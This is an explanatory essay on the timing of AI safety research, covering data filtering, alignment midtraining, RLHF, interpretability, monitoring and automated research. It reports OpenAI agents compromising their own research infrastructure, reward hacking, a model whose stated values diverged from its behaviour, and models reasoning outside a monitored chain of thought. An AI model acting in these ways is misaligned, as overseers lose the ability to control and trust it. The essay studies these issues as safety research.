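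Results from small experiments may also not hold for the largest models. Minder and colleagues point out that leading companies already use about as much computing power for reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers, as for pretraining. None of the early measures described above has been tested with anywhere near that much later training.

The evidence is mixed on whether these methods work better at larger scale. Minder and colleagues found that early comments on the moral dilemmas had an advantage of about 4 points in a smaller run and 19 in the larger one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) likewise found that filtering works better as pretraining grows, though only in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). But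 *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions a 2025 finding that one version of filtering was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, a much larger model that OpenAI released for anyone to download.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained finished base models of up to 110 billion parameters on extra documents about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships. They then post-trained the models on examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 post-training examples with ones that favoured profit, although the model still endorsed the charter when asked about it in conversation.

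Baines and colleagues added their documents at the end of pretraining, so values taught from the beginning might last longer. Still, developers can't ignore post-training, where a few careless examples could reverse an early safety measure. A test that only asks the model about its values might not reveal the change.

### What developers do

Developers use both kinds of measure. O'Brien and colleagues found that several, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data by 2025. None gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering worked.

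According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining text. After pretraining, they trained one copy of the model for safety and another for ability, then combined what the two had learned. They plan to use filters aimed at individual harms for later models. The early measures therefore dealt mostly with privacy and decency, and the developers left the principles the model should follow to post-training.

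## The objection that early safety work may not fit later systems

The researchers in these experiments could train a model, attack it and see where their safeguard failed, but nobody can do this with a system that hasn't been built. Anyone preparing for such a system has to guess how it will work, which of its hazards will be serious and what its developers will still be able to change. If they guess wrong, they may carefully solve a problem that never arises and neglect the real hazard. People who wait can study the actual system, so they may achieve more in the same time. A wrong early idea can also do lasting damage, since founder effects apply to bad choices as well as good ones.

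David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a young technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission of the 1900s, which thought the motor car's most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. A car safety programme based on that finding would have started early, but it would have focused on surfacing roads instead of preventing the more serious harms that cars later caused.

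Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that are easy to reverse and to keep looking for signs of a mistake. This differs somewhat from building safety in early, because Hendrycks and Mazeika want designers to commit to safety features while the design is open, whereas Collingridge wanted them to keep it open longer.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call a similar problem the "evidence dilemma": developers have to prepare for severe harms before they have clear evidence that a system could cause them. The paper's approach is to plan only a few steps ahead, preparing for abilities that could plausibly emerge from current training methods and leaving new risks from superintelligence for later. This relies on the assumption that AI improves without large sudden jumps, so that each generation of models can expose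 mistakes in the plans for the next.

### Ord's case for waiting

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), asked when an hour of work does the most good. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant threats less clearly than near ones. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk was more serious, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

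Other kinds of work gain from an early start. It helps to learn early that a movement is heading in the wrong direction, and a person who learns a skill early can use it for longer. Ord suggested that one early hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of later work. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on strategy, skills and growth, and leaving most research on specific risks until later.

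Ord also accepts that some research needs a long series of stages, as Hendrycks and Mazeika argue, but is less certain of this than of any other reason to start early. The business examples Ord knew took a couple of years at most. That would justify starting a few years before a system arrives, but hardly several decades.

Hendrycks and colleagues urge researchers not to put off safety work, but their 2021 paper also gives the objection some support. They write that safety methods for electromechanical hardware did not generalise to software, and they expect software methods not to generalise to machine learning. A programmer writes explicit instructions and can often trace a fault to a few lines. A neural network's behaviour comes from learned weights, which nobody can divide neatly into parts, and a short patch won't remove all its errors. If each new kind of system has needed new safety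 methods, the methods of 2021 might not work on strong AI either.

One answer is that the general advice has lasted longer than the methods. Engineers still look for hazards at the concept stage, as they did with missiles, although Fleming and Leveson had to invent a new technique to do it well for air traffic control. Today's methods also have a better chance of working on strong AI if current algorithms become part of it, which Hendrycks and Mazeika think is possible.

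### How likely does early work have to be to fit?

A small change to the earlier break-even calculation accounts for this doubt. Suppose that a system will certainly need a fix, that the fix takes 1 unit of effort now or *m* units later, and that early work has a probability *p* of applying to the finished system. Someone who starts now spends 1 unit and, if the work doesn't apply, another *m* later. The expected effort is 1 + (1 − *p*)*m*, compared with *m* for waiting. Starting now therefore takes less effort on average when *p* is greater than 1/*m*.

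The table uses invented numbers. Its last two columns assume that early work has a 30% chance of applying.

| Cost of a late fix (*m*) | Starting now is cheaper if *p* is above | Expected cost of starting now | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 8.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.4 | 2 |
| 1 | 100%, so never | 1.7 | 1 |

If the system may not need the fix at all, *p* has to be multiplied by the probability that it will. With a 50% chance that the system needs the fix and a 30% chance that the early version applies, the combined probability is 15%, so a late fix must cost at least 6.7 times as much as an early one to justify starting now.

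The calculation assumes that early and late fixes work equally well, that nobody suffers harm in the meantime, and that early work either applies completely or is useless. The last assumption is the least realistic. In the middle row of the table, starting now becomes the option that takes less work if a failed early attempt still saves about 29% of the later work.

If nobody can add a safety fix later, the loss from waiting is the harm that the unprotected system does. If that harm is equivalent to 100 units of effort, one unit of early work needs only a 1% chance of applying for its expected benefit to equal the effort. The harm from an existential catastrophe is so large that this comparison justifies almost any early project, however speculative. The comparison then can't help researchers choose between projects, and those with limited time still have to ask which project is most likely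 to apply.

The same calculation shows where Ord disagrees with Hendrycks and Mazeika. An hour of early work replaces *m* hours of later work with probability *p*, so it is worth *pm* later hours on average. Ord guesses that *pm* is below 0.1. If the same work took ten times as long later, early work would have to apply less than 1% of the time for Ord to be right. But Ord expects later researchers to have better tools, which could make *m* less than 1.

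Ord's argument is compatible with the engineering cost ratios because the ratios measure how hard it is to change a design that other people have already built on, while Ord was writing about research. A safety method may become easier to discover over time but harder to install in a finished system. This favours leaving room for a safety feature in the design early, even if nobody yet knows the best version of it.

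### Three lines of early research

Anomaly detection, the example Hendrycks and Mazeika chose, has carried over in part to later systems. Much of the early research used image classifiers, whose fixed categories made it fairly clear what counted as unfamiliar. Language models are trained on much of the web, so few inputs are clearly unfamiliar, and a dangerous request may look ordinary. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, proposed a version for such models called mechanistic anomaly detection. It would flag an answer if the model's internal activity suggested that the model had produced it in an unusual way.

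Early researchers were right that developers would need to monitor their models, but partly wrong about how monitoring would work. Developers now often use tools other than anomaly detectors. Shah and colleagues list classifiers that estimate the probability of harm, methods that use a model's internal activity, and human audits. A classifier usually learns from examples of known harms, so it may miss new methods of misuse that an anomaly detector should catch. Both tools can cause the "alarm fatigue" that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about, in which operators start to ignore a detector that raises too many false alarms.

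Learning from human preferences has carried over much better. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train an AI system towards a goal that is hard to write as a formula. People watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. A second network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions were used to reward the system. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

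OpenAI applied the method to language models two years later. In 2022 it reported that people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. ChatGPT, released that November, used the same approach, and training on human preferences became a standard part of post-training. Christiano and colleagues had tested their method on simulated robots and video games, so it also worked on a very different kind of system.

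The method may have spread so widely because it also made models more useful to customers. A method that only reduces risk may not attract the same demand. The method also hasn't solved the safety problem for strong AI. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano expects better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. But he thinks no single current approach gives people a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence.

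Mechanistic interpretability may be a line of safety research that carried over poorly to later systems, though researchers disagree about this. Researchers in the field try to work out the computations inside a neural network, much as a programmer might reconstruct the source code of a finished program. In a 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues hoped that this work might even reveal safety problems in powerful models before anyone built them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026) quotes that paper on the field's original motives.

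By December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for more direct work on safety problems, as Neel Nanda and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Earlier that year the team had tested sparse autoencoders, which try to split a network's activity into separate meaningful features, but a much simpler method was better at spotting harmful requests. According to the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

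Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field drew the wrong lesson from one of its first test subjects, an image network called InceptionV1. Researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer, and many concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run out of neurons. They then built tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. Cammarata now blames the network's architecture and weak research tools. With ordinary improvements to the architecture but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

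Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, the goal may be within reach after all, but researchers will have spent years on tools for a problem that came largely from an unrepresentative early network. That would be a harmful founder effect and a clear example of what the objection predicts.

In a discussion on *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research said that mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for AI safety overall, because the people working on it could have done something else.

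Three hand-picked cases can't show how often early safety research succeeds. People remember the successes, and they can describe the purpose of a line of research broadly enough to make it look successful. A fair estimate would need a full list of the research programmes from some past year and a standard for judging them. Braun, who started that discussion, had planned to list ambitious safety work that had not succeeded, but felt uncomfortable choosing what to include without a more thorough analysis.

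### Benchmarks, people and tested ideas

Early research can be useful even if its methods fail. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that a good dataset or benchmark makes a vague goal concrete and gives other researchers something to work on. They also value finding dead ends. Both can reduce the work needed for a later fix, even when the early fix doesn't apply.

Vaccine research provides an example from outside AI of early work that helped with a later problem. Before 2020, scientists had learned how to hold a key protein of the MERS coronavirus in the shape that best trains the immune system. MERS never became a pandemic, but several vaccine makers used the same technique against COVID-19. Much of the earlier work still applied because the two viruses were closely related.

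Trained people can adapt even more easily, since they can move to a new problem if the old one proves unimportant. Ord makes a similar point about money, influence and other general resources. He also accepts early research on specific risks if it shows whether a risk is real, or earns the subject enough academic respect to attract more researchers. Much of what Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend would qualify, so their disagreement with Ord is smaller in practice than the estimate of a tenth suggests.

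But a benchmark can also keep a field working on the wrong problem. Hendrycks and colleagues noted in 2021 that most research on adversarial robustness assumed an attacker who could make only very small changes to an image. A real attacker can make any change that gets past the filter, such as rotating a copyrighted picture or completely rewriting malware. The simplified problem was easy to measure, which helped research progress but also kept many researchers working on it. A field that relies on early benchmarks therefore has to be willing to replace them.

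### Shorter forecasts and automated research

Ord's advice depended on having plenty of time. In 2014 he cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate was an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. Many forecasters now expect it much sooner. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance at over 50% that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Ege Erdil puts it at about 20%.

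Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon weaken the objection, because a system two years away will probably resemble current ones more than one 25 years away. Some of the hazards have also already occurred. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its own agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026). The company shut down and rebuilt part of its training environment, and stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

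Efforts that take years to produce results also become less attractive when advanced AI is expected sooner. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 may finish too late to influence the first systems of concern, and a recruiting drive has less time to grow. Ord expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from building a movement to technical work, and shorter forecasts bring that shift forward.

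Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of neural networks, but now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Jack Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that developers often look for misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so the team wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

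Safety methods can become outdated within a few model generations, even if researchers develop them on the best models available. Planning only 18 months ahead reduces this problem but may exclude research whose uses nobody can foresee. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin choosing only projects expected to produce results within ten years. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan their combined work with this uncertainty in mind. A field could follow that advice by putting most of its effort into preparing for the next few years and some into research that would matter only if strong AI takes longer.

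Automated research could be a reason to wait, because it may make later safety work much easier. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. According to Efosa Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

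Suppose an early fix costs 1 unit and a late fix would cost 10 units with human labour alone, but automation makes the late fix 20 times cheaper. The late fix then costs 0.5 units, and waiting looks better even if early work were certain to apply. If there is also a 5% chance that the system arrives before anyone finishes the late fix and then does harm worth 100 units, the expected cost of waiting rises to about 5.5 units. Starting now is then cheaper if early work has more than an 18% chance of applying. With these invented numbers, the risk of running out of time matters far more than the cost of the work.

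Automation could increase that risk because the same agents also speed up the development of more capable models. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but warns that safety progress may not keep pace. Its agents also still needed help with longer work. Between February and July 2026, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

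Early benchmarks may become more valuable as research labour gets cheaper, since an automated researcher needs a way to tell whether a safety method works. High-level planning still accounts for a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents write, and people decide which questions to pursue. Cheaper research labour will therefore help most with hazards that people have already noticed and learned to measure.
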